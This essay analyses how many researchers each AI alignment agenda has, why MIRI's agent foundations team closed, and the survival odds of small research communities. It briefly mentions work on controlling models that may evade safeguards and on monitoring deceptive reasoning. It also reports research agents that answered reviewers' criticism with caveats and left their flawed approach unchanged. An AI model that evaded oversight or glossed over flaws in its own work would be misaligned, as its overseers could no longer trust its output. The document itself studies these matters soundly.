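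Sorbian studies shows that a discipline with one professorship can last, but not how often this happens. Finding the survival rate would require following every discipline that was equally small in a given year, including those that later merged or disappeared from the register. Counting professorships isn't enough to determine whether a discipline survived a merger, because that may depend on whether the larger department keeps training specialists in it.

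None of these cases supports a fixed minimum number of researchers. Researchers left foliation theory at a time when it was attracting people from several fields, whereas Sorbian studies has lasted for decades with a single chair. But a very small community has no margin for bad luck. Three people started the second proof of the classification, and when Gorenstein died, two years before the first volume appeared, the other two carried on. If he had been working alone, the project might well have ended.

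## How many people work on each alignment agenda, and who trains the next ones?

Nobody keeps official statistics on alignment researchers, so the available headcounts are estimates that people in the field have made from public information. The most detailed, from September 2025, is about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, across 68 active organisations, and roughly another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment because it also includes work such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from attackers.

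The analyst who made the count used an AI search tool to find organisations. He then looked at each one's website, its staff's LinkedIn pages and its published work, and guessed how many people worked on safety. This method was prone to error. Apart Research, for example, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Another version of the count has 67 active organisations and 604 FTEs.

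By the same count, the number of FTEs has grown by 21 per cent a year, but this rate is less reliable than the total. The calculation assumes every organisation has always been its present size, so it counts 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year it began. This overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. For 2015 the method gives about 50 FTEs, but someone who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people doing such research. In 2022 the same analyst estimated that the technical field had 300 FTEs. Doubling in three years would mean growth of 26 per cent a year, though part of the increase comes from organisations missing from the earlier list.

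### Who is missing from the count?

The main objection to the count is that it covers only people at organisations known for AI safety and misses others who work on it. An academic who studies how to make language models honest may never describe the work as safety research. Critics also pointed to Chinese research institutes and to university programmes in "responsible AI". One critic noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the latest figures might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

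Counting the staff of AI companies makes an even larger difference to the total. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, the routine training that companies use to make their models behave as intended. The headcount includes 15 FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, so it must leave most of these people out. Whether the field has 600 members or well over 1,000 therefore depends largely on whether ordinary model training counts as safety research.

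A 2026 analysis counted papers instead of people. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, and two of the three conferences had already accepted 999 in 2026. The analysts could check the full text of 954 of those 999, and found links to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150. Their list of organisations was incomplete, but the result supports the critics, because a headcount of safety organisations would apparently miss the people who wrote about five in six of these papers.

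### Large agendas and small ones

These omissions matter less for comparing agendas, because the differences between agendas are large. In the 2025 headcount, ten organisations working mainly on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, had about 122 FTEs in total. Three organisations working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents, had 8. Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards interpretability, whatever they work on.

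Arb Research's estimates are for separate agendas. The table shows a selection from the review's website, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety.

| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations the parts of a model perform | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50–100 |
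| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to evade safeguards | 5–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method would work if it had enough resources | 5–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how concepts form and how to translate them between minds | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Keep a system's goals intact when it modifies itself | 1–10 |
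| Brain-like AGI safety | Find out how the brain produces social and moral instincts | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a theory of agents that defines when two of them are aligned | 3 |

Arb Research calls its review shallow because its staff are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" give the same range of 30 to 60 FTEs and the same names. People can appear under several agendas, so adding the estimates would count some of them more than once. A reader from AE Studio, which has an entry in the review, reported that the titles of the entry's three listed papers were invented, although the links worked. The entry also cited a critique that didn't exist.

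A range of 1 to 10 is also too wide to show whether an agenda is in danger, because a community with one supervisor is far more likely to die out by chance than one with ten.

Even so, the contrast between theory and interpretability is too large to result from careless estimates. Arb Research gives figures for eight theoretical agendas, and none has more than ten FTEs. Of its 14 interpretability agendas, 13 have an upper estimate of 30 or more. The conference papers show a similar gap, with 657 on interpretability since 2019 and 27 on agent foundations.

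But conference papers are a poor measure of the work on some agendas. The same count includes only nine papers on control in eight years, while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on it from one year. Many researchers in this field publish on blogs and forums, and theorists may do so more than most.

### Why the largest agent foundations team closed

Researchers in agent foundations study questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal and how an agent could trust a modified version of itself. Until 2024 the largest team working on these questions was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. According to the 2025 headcount, the team had about 10 FTEs, more than the three surviving organisations combined.

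In a strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) described how its priorities had changed. It began in 2000, aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to the alignment problem around 2003. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that this programme had largely failed. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand the team. In the update, it announced that it would now probably prioritise policy and communications over research.

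In its newsletter that June, MIRI (2024) said the team would leave at the end of the month. The team's sponsors within the institute, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. They decided against both but gave no reason in the newsletter.

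The institute did not blame the quality of the research, which the newsletter called "stellar", or mention any difficulty finding recruits. In the discussion of a later fundraiser by MIRI (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion said the team had been "a slam dunk at the time". By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. It thought extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended development of the most advanced AI.

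The closure was a common shock. According to the headcount, one employer's decision eliminated 10 of the 18 full-time-equivalent positions in organisations devoted to agent foundations. Training more successors would not have prevented this, because the people who paid for the work had stopped believing it could succeed in time.

One reader of MIRI's strategy update thought the institute was giving up too early. They guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. If so, their slow progress is weak evidence that the problem is too hard, and more people with different assumptions might solve it. MIRI's leaders could accept all this and still close the team if they thought the new people would arrive too late.

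The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much time is left. In late 2023 the institute polled most of its researchers on how long AI would take to reach human-level generality, and the median answer was nine years. On that forecast, someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2024 would have about three years after graduating to use what they had learned, and hardly any time to train a successor. On a forecast of 30 years, the same student could become a supervisor and train several.

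OpenAI also lost an alignment team in 2024, when it disbanded Superalignment after the team's two leaders left, but in this case the research continued elsewhere. One of the team's topics was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Arb Research lists four pieces of work on this topic from the following year and estimates that 2 to 20 full-time equivalents work on it. None of the three researchers Arb names for the topic is on its list of OpenAI's staff. A method that uses ordinary machine-learning skills is probably easier for outsiders to take up than one with its own mathematics.

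### What happened to the team's members?

MIRI expected the team's members to continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, described his experience in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. The decision about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications then took up more. He had been out of work for over a month, had not yet found funding, and had opened an account where readers could pay for his research directly.

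Supporters also tried to find the group a new institutional home. They set up the Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money on behalf of several former members. Someone involved commented on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that AFFINE had received only relatively small amounts and that the group still had no new home.

At least three members kept publishing related work after the closure. Arb Research's list for the year to November 2025 includes Demski's writing on trust between agents, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat and a paper on causality by Scott Garrabrant and others. But the closure left them without an employer that could hire assistants or host students, so it may have harmed their ability to train successors more than their own output.

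Independent researchers are also easy to miss. The headcount's 8 FTEs in agent foundations are 5 at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal, with none from the former MIRI team. Arb Research gives no estimate for agent foundations, but it names eight people, including Demski and Eisenstat. Those eight don't include Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten works it lists under the agenda. The number of active researchers is clearly higher than eight, but these sources don't show by how much.

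Five of the eight people named were associated with Dovetail, the organisation led by Alex Altair. He put its average size in 2024 at 2 FTEs, so most of them must have worked part-time or for part of the year. An agenda can therefore have several people listed under it while very few work on it full-time. If Dovetail closed, more than half of those listed would lose their organisation.

### An agenda with three researchers

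The learning-theoretic agenda is smaller still. Its founder, Vanessa Kosoy, wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. Arb Research estimates that three FTEs work on it and names Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

The agenda has four funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, and two British public bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute. If one withdrew, the others might keep it going, which gives it some protection from the kind of shock that ended MIRI's team. Many other safety researchers depend more heavily on one source. Among the conference papers since 2019, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten.

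The agenda has four funders, but they don't make up for its shortage of teachers. If Kosoy stopped working, the agenda would lose its founder, who is one of its roughly three researchers. There are some signs that others are learning its methods. Of the six pieces of work that Arb Research lists, one is by Brittany Gelb and another by Marcus Ogren, neither of whom is among the three people named. Gelb's explains why the agenda needs an alternative to standard Bayesian reasoning, which should help newcomers who can't learn directly from Kosoy. But someone who has written one paper or introduction is still far from being able to supervise.

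The agenda may also gain people from learning theory, a much larger neighbouring field of computer science that studies what a system can learn from data and how quickly. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the Alignment Project programme, sets out open problems for researchers in that field, one of which draws on Kosoy's work.

The problem starts from an ideal reasoner that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones, which no real computer can do. Kosoy and others want a more limited language for hypotheses, in which a computer could find the best plan in a reasonable time and calculate the agent's regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done. A learning theorist could work on this without first spending years in alignment, and might then become interested in the rest of the agenda.

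However, most of the document concerns other questions, such as how training shapes the behaviour of neural networks. A theorist who responds to it can choose from dozens of problems, most of which would lead to larger agendas.

### How do newcomers learn?

In established sciences, most researchers learn their methods during a doctorate. The 2025 headcount includes 14 active university groups or centres, with about 125 FTEs in total. They work on topics such as interpretability, language models and cooperation between AI systems, and the headcount lists none of them under agent foundations. A doctoral student can choose from several labs to learn interpretability, but has to find a sympathetic supervisor in mathematics, computer science or philosophy to work on agent foundations.

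Such supervisors exist. Wyeth wrote one of his papers with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of ideal agents. But a student in an ordinary department may be the only person there working on the topic, and students find it harder than established researchers to manage without local colleagues.

Several shorter programmes try to fill the gap:

- MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers carry out a research project with an experienced mentor. It covers many agendas.
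- PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings in researchers from other disciplines, including biology and the social sciences.
- Iliad runs events and training for people who want to apply mathematics to alignment.
- Dovetail offers fellowships in agent foundations itself.

MATS has become an important source of published research. In the 2026 count of conference papers, analysts credited it with leading 48 safety papers, slightly more than the Canadian institute Mila (46) or Google DeepMind (42). The comparison favours MATS, because the analysts credited fellowship programmes even when papers mentioned them only in the acknowledgements. Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 papers, but most of those did not count as led by the company.

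A programme like MATS can't train more people in an agenda than its mentors have time for. It can expand quickly in interpretability, where 100 or more people know the methods. In an agenda with three researchers, each fellow takes up a noticeable part of one researcher's working week, and the programme can't take any fellows in a year when none of the three mentors.

The share of former fellows who stay in AI safety is a poor guide to whether an agenda is replacing its members. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and 80 are still in the field five years later. That is an excellent result for the field, but if only four of the 80 work on agent foundations and none of them teaches anyone, the programme has added nothing to that agenda's replacement number. To find out whether small agendas benefit, programmes would have to track which agenda each former fellow works on and whether they become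 a mentor.

### Are mentors or paid posts scarcer?

The growth rate of AI safety as a whole suggests that the field has few experienced mentors relative to the number of newcomers who need guidance. If the number of FTEs grows by 21 per cent a year and nobody leaves, half of the staff will have joined within the past 3.6 years. If people also leave at 11 per cent a year, as they did in American science, and newcomers are no more likely to leave than anyone else, half will have joined within the past 2.3 years.

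Some newcomers are experienced researchers from other parts of machine learning, so they need less guidance than these figures imply. They may be able to supervise a project on language models almost at once, but would find it much harder to supervise one in agent foundations or the learning-theoretic agenda, where few of the methods are widely used elsewhere.

In agent foundations, however, the more direct evidence points to a shortage of paid posts. More than a month after MIRI's team lost its posts in 2024, at least one experienced researcher still had no job or funding. Even people with the necessary skills and a university post can struggle to find paid time for such work. The philosopher Steve Petersen, for example, works on a theory of abstraction related to Eisenstat's. In *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, a friend appealed for 12k a semester to release him from teaching one course.

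The three organisations devoted to agent foundations have only 8 FTEs between them, so newcomers can't expect many openings. If 11 per cent of staff leave each year, about one post will open annually, and growth of 21 per cent would add fewer than two more. Dovetail alone had five people associated with it in 2024, so even a small fellowship could train more people than these organisations would hire. Some fellows will find grants or university posts, but others will probably move to interpretability or evaluations, where there are more jobs.

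These cases may overstate the shortage, because they come from public appeals for money, which people who find jobs easily have no reason to make. They also mostly concern one difficult year. But they show that agent foundations had people who could teach but not enough money to pay them all. Larger fellowships would not have solved that problem, whereas a salary for someone like Demski would have kept an experienced researcher at work and given students someone to learn from.

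## How many researchers does an alignment agenda need?

No one seems to have published a tested minimum for an alignment agenda. The closest thing is a hiring target from Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Timaeus, which wants to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists "a critical mass of world-class researchers" among the things Resolution needs, but doesn't give a number. The target is for a whole portfolio of agendas, so it is weak evidence of how many people any one of them needs.

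Any number for a single agenda therefore depends on assumptions, above all about how quickly people leave.

### How quickly can a small agenda empty?

Over a few years, retirements matter less than other departures. A researcher retires after perhaps 30 years, but in any year may take a better-paid job, move to another agenda or fail to get a grant.

Suppose each researcher on an agenda has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and nobody new joins. The chance that a given researcher is still there after five years is 0.8^5, or 0.328, so the chance that they have left is 0.672. The chance that all n researchers have left is 0.672^n, which is 45 per cent for two researchers, 14 per cent for five and 2 per cent for ten.

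An agenda can be in serious trouble long before the last person leaves, so ten people may be less safe than they appear on this measure. An agenda that starts with ten people has a 31 per cent chance of having fewer than three left after five years.

In the table, one recruit joins at the end of each year and is as likely to leave as anyone else. In the last column, only the original members and recruits with at least three years in the agenda count as experienced.

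| People at the start | Nobody left, no recruits | Fewer than 3 left, no recruits | Fewer than 3 left, one recruit a year | Fewer than 3 experienced people left, one recruit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 100% | 9% | 83% |
| 5 | 14% | 80% | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 2% | 31% | 0.5% | 15% |

Recruiting one person a year almost eliminates the risk that a group of ten shrinks to one or two people, but it only halves the risk that the group is left with one or two experienced people, because the latest recruits have not had time to learn much.

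The 20 per cent departure rate is a guess, and the results are very sensitive to it. At 11 per cent, the rate in American science, the chance that a group of ten shrinks to fewer than three without recruitment falls from 31 per cent to 2 per cent. Alignment researchers may well leave faster than that, since many depend on short grants and AI companies pay more, but nobody appears to have measured the rate for any agenda.

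### A shared employer or funder

The calculation also assumes that people leave one at a time. Suppose instead that ten people work for one employer, which each year has a 5 per cent chance of ending its work on the agenda, and that all of them stop working on it if that happens. The chance that nobody is left after five years rises from 2 per cent to 24 per cent. It is 11 per cent if the ten are split evenly between two such employers, and 6 per cent if they are split evenly among five.

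Those five employers may all depend on the same funder. If the funder also has a 5 per cent chance each year of withdrawing from the agenda, the risk rises back to 28 per cent. Recruitment hardly helps with this kind of loss, because the recruits lose their posts too.

There is little evidence on how often employers drop an agenda. The 2025 headcount lists only three of its 70 organisations as closed, which suggests a rate well below 5 per cent. One of the three, New York University's Alignment Research Group, may still be active, since NYU (2026) reported in July that it had just joined a Microsoft programme for testing AI systems. But the true rate could be higher, because a list compiled mostly from websites will tend to miss organisations that have disappeared, and an employer can drop one agenda while staying open. My assumption that everyone gives up is too pessimistic, since several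 of MIRI's former researchers kept publishing after their team closed.

Resolution shows how reducing one risk can increase another. Its grant is $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing it needs. This funding makes its researchers less likely to leave for lack of a salary. But people who used to work for two employers now share one, and Coefficient Giving will be the only funder at first. Resolution plans to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

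### Three estimates

To estimate how many people are needed to keep a skill, suppose that at least two must have it, so that each can notice the other's mistakes. Suppose also that people leave independently at 20 per cent a year, and that a 5 per cent risk of dropping below two over five years is acceptable.

| Experienced people who must remain after five years | Needed at the start, no recruits | Needed at the start, one recruit a year |
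|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |

The agenda then needs 13 people with the skill if it recruits nobody and ten if it recruits one person a year. If people left at 11 per cent a year, seven would be enough without any recruits. These numbers apply only to skills that nobody outside the agenda has. Henrich's model gives a similar figure, 11 people for a moderately hard skill, but this is a coincidence because his threshold comes from errors in copying, while mine comes from people leaving.

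A community with five supervisors needs about five trainees to replace the supervisors who leave, or about ten people in all. This assumes that training takes three years, that trainees leave at the same rate as supervisors, 20 per cent a year, and that everyone who finishes gets a post and becomes a supervisor. The community loses one supervisor a year on average. About half of those who start training will finish, so two people have to start each year, and about five will be in training at any time.

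A community that has been doing this for a few years has about a 2 per cent chance of having fewer than two supervisors five years from now. For a community with three supervisors and one new trainee a year, the chance is 18 per cent. These figures generously assume that everyone who finishes training becomes a supervisor. If only half do, four people have to start each year, and the community needs about 15 members, ten of them trainees.

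No similar calculation is possible for progress, because nobody knows how hard the problems are. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research and had about four FTEs in the 2025 headcount, is looking for ways to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does. Its executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and expects the staff to grow rapidly. Four people were evidently enough to pursue an idea that he considers one of the best available, but a 10 per cent chance of success gives little reason to call any number of researchers sufficient.

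How many agendas the field needs may be a better question than how many people each one needs. If ten agendas each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, having ten would be no better than having one. For this reason, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) recommends pursuing agendas with "decorrelated failure modes".

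People disagree about how many such attempts exist. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, names only the Alignment Research Center, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals as working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. One commenter put the number at a few hundred people, because he expects much of the work on today's models to remain useful. If he is right, a small theoretical agenda doesn't have to solve everything itself.

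### The case for two to five people

In Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023), *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time. Outsiders find their work hard to follow, and a group may solve several parts of a problem before it has anything to show.

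Theoretical work also needs little besides people. Alex Altair of Dovetail writes in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. He checks his ideas by talking to other researchers, which takes only a few colleagues. A team of four can do this without the meetings and management that a team of 40 needs. Among physicists, the small groups that lasted longest were those whose members hardly changed.

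The team's survival then depends on its members staying. If each of five people has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year instead of a 20 per cent chance, the probability that fewer than three remain after five years falls from 80 per cent to 8 per cent. A funder could therefore do more good for a team of this size by offering five years of secure salaries than by adding two more people on one-year grants.

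Choosing the team is difficult. Gietelink Oldenziel warns that many people who claim deep expertise are mistaken or worse, and he guesses that at least 90 per cent of academic science is irrelevant or bad. He concludes that funders should make many very specific bets, as venture capitalists do. His argument supports small teams but implies that most of them will fail.

### The case for a dozen or more

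A team of five may do excellent work and still have nobody to continue it. By the estimates above, an agenda needs roughly 10 to 15 people to keep its specialized skills and train successors. They should be spread across several employers and funders, so that one decision can't remove them all. A community of that size can also give students a choice of supervisor.

Resolution also argues for size on the grounds that partial results from different agendas can complete each other. One of its examples is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Game theory may show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, but this is useless if training never gets the systems to that strategy in practice. Whether it does is a question for learning theory, and a team of three is unlikely to have experts in both fields.

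This is a reason to put people in one building, whereas the argument about shocks is a reason to spread them out. Resolution points out that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have very few chances to build on each other's work (six in three years, for example). To keep the advantages of small groups, it plans to let a handful of research directors choose their teams' direction and hire their own staff. That should protect the variety of its research, but not the researchers' jobs if the organisation fails.

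A dozen people in several places could get some of both benefits by meeting often. The meetings would take time and travel money, but much less than rebuilding an agenda after its only employer has closed.

### The case that paid posts matter more than numbers

Others would say that the size of a community doesn't matter if there is no money to employ its members. Agent foundations was in roughly this position after MIRI's team closed, when training more researchers would not have created more jobs.

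Some evidence suggests that posts were scarce elsewhere too. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by someone who was hiring for Apollo Research in its early days, estimates that many more applicants met a reasonable standard than the organisation could take. It suggests that the applicants in that hiring round alone could staff a handful of new organisations. However, they were applying to test AI models and might not have been able to supervise work in a mathematical theory.

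By 2026 the shortage seems to have shifted from money to experienced researchers, at least for well-connected organisations. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution now says that one obstacle to spending money is the lack of experienced researchers to found new organisations, and admits that it may make this shortage worse by recruiting the same people. If it hires two of the three supervisors in a small agenda to work on something else, that agenda loses them just as it would if they had joined an AI company.

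I think the argument about posts is correct but incomplete. Posts are necessary for all three purposes, but how quickly they help depends on the purpose. A new salary can keep an experienced researcher at work next month, but training another takes years. An agenda that loses its supervisors in a year with little funding may be unable to use the money when it returns.

One way to shorten the delay is to recruit people who are already senior in another field. In the 2023 dialogue, Matt MacDermott suggests reversing the usual fellowship, so that a junior person who knows the alignment literature joins an established researcher in a subject such as information theory, and together they look for a connection between the two fields. The junior would get an experienced mentor, and the agenda may gain a supervisor who doesn't have to be trained from scratch. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders,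 took a somewhat similar path when he left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Nora Ammann doubts that juniors should be central to MacDermott's scheme, and thinks workshops and personal contacts would do more to attract senior people.

### Do the thresholds for departments apply?

Borrowing a number from Kenna and Berche would avoid all these assumptions, but it is unclear which number to use. Agent foundations resembles mathematics, so perhaps it needs the six people they give for applied mathematics, or the two or fewer they give for pure mathematics. For an agenda closer to computer science, the number could be about 6, 16 or 25.

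The numbers don't transfer to an alignment agenda, because the model counts links between people in one department. Twelve researchers who work in pairs at six universities form 66 possible pairs, but only six of these are in the same place. Spreading the 12 people out need not ruin their work, yet the model's line for applied mathematics gives a quality of only 10 for a department of two, compared with about 35 for a department of 12.

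Kenna and Berche's model counts the benefit of working with people elsewhere as part of each researcher's individual strength, along with access to resources and the burden of teaching. It therefore can't be used to work out how many distant colleagues a researcher needs, which is the number that matters for an agenda spread over many sites. The German dismissals suggest that established researchers can do well with distant colleagues.

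### Can AI systems do some of the work?

If AI systems can do part of the research, an agenda might need fewer people. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 gave very different results, although both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known faults in smaller models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from public benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closed. A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one benchmark or if it damaged the model's general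 abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding hardware, while the researchers were paid $150.

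Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen's team see the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. One paper was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data have changed. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing for experiments. The original researchers reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale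 of 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

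Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

The results most likely differ because the tasks differ. When a task has a good benchmark, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best one. Otherwise, somebody has to judge whether a result answers the question and when to start again, and the agents were bad at this. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) for the concern that people may fail to notice an automated researcher's mistakes on such tasks.

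AI is therefore likely to help most in agendas that already have benchmarks, which tend to be the larger ones. Theory is an intermediate case because a computer can check a formal proof, but not whether a definition captures what matters about an agent. Resolution expects proof checking to make automated work in theory easier to trust, but it also thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

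Agents are also a poor substitute for a variety of people. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods that Chen's agents proposed were versions of one existing technique. Running 100 copies of a model may therefore explore one approach thoroughly without proposing another. The agents did seem to benefit from sharing their results. When they could not read each other's, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23 to 17 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

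Where AI reduces the number of people needed for progress, it may also make an agenda more fragile. Suppose six of an agenda's ten researchers mostly write code and run experiments, and AI agents take over their work. The remaining four may get as much done as the ten did. But if each researcher has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year and the group recruits nobody, the chance that all four have left after five years is 20 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for all ten in the original group. The chance that fewer than three remain is 89 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the original group.

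### What happens to junior researchers?

In both experiments, the agents did well at tasks that supervisors often give to beginners, such as searching the literature and getting code to run. A supervisor who can get these tasks done for $4 an hour has less reason to take on a student. If students learn judgement partly by doing this work and having someone correct it, fewer of them will develop the judgement that the agents lacked.

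I know of no direct measurement of this effect among alignment researchers, but one organisation's hiring plans show a sign of it. Resolution is investing heavily in automation and doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. It says this may reduce opportunities for them, which it would regret because healthy fields have strong contact between generations. It also says AI systems don't yet have as much tacit knowledge as the best researchers. Its hiring policy may have little to do with AI, since any new organisation in a hurry would prefer experienced staff.

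AI could also make it easier to train new researchers. A student who has an agent to run experiments can test an idea in an afternoon and find out sooner if it is wrong. Agents can also leave better records. The agents in Chen's experiment had to describe each method before they saw its result, and then posted the score and code where the other agents could read them, even when the method failed. A newcomer to a small agenda could consult such a record even after everyone who remembered the failed attempts had left.
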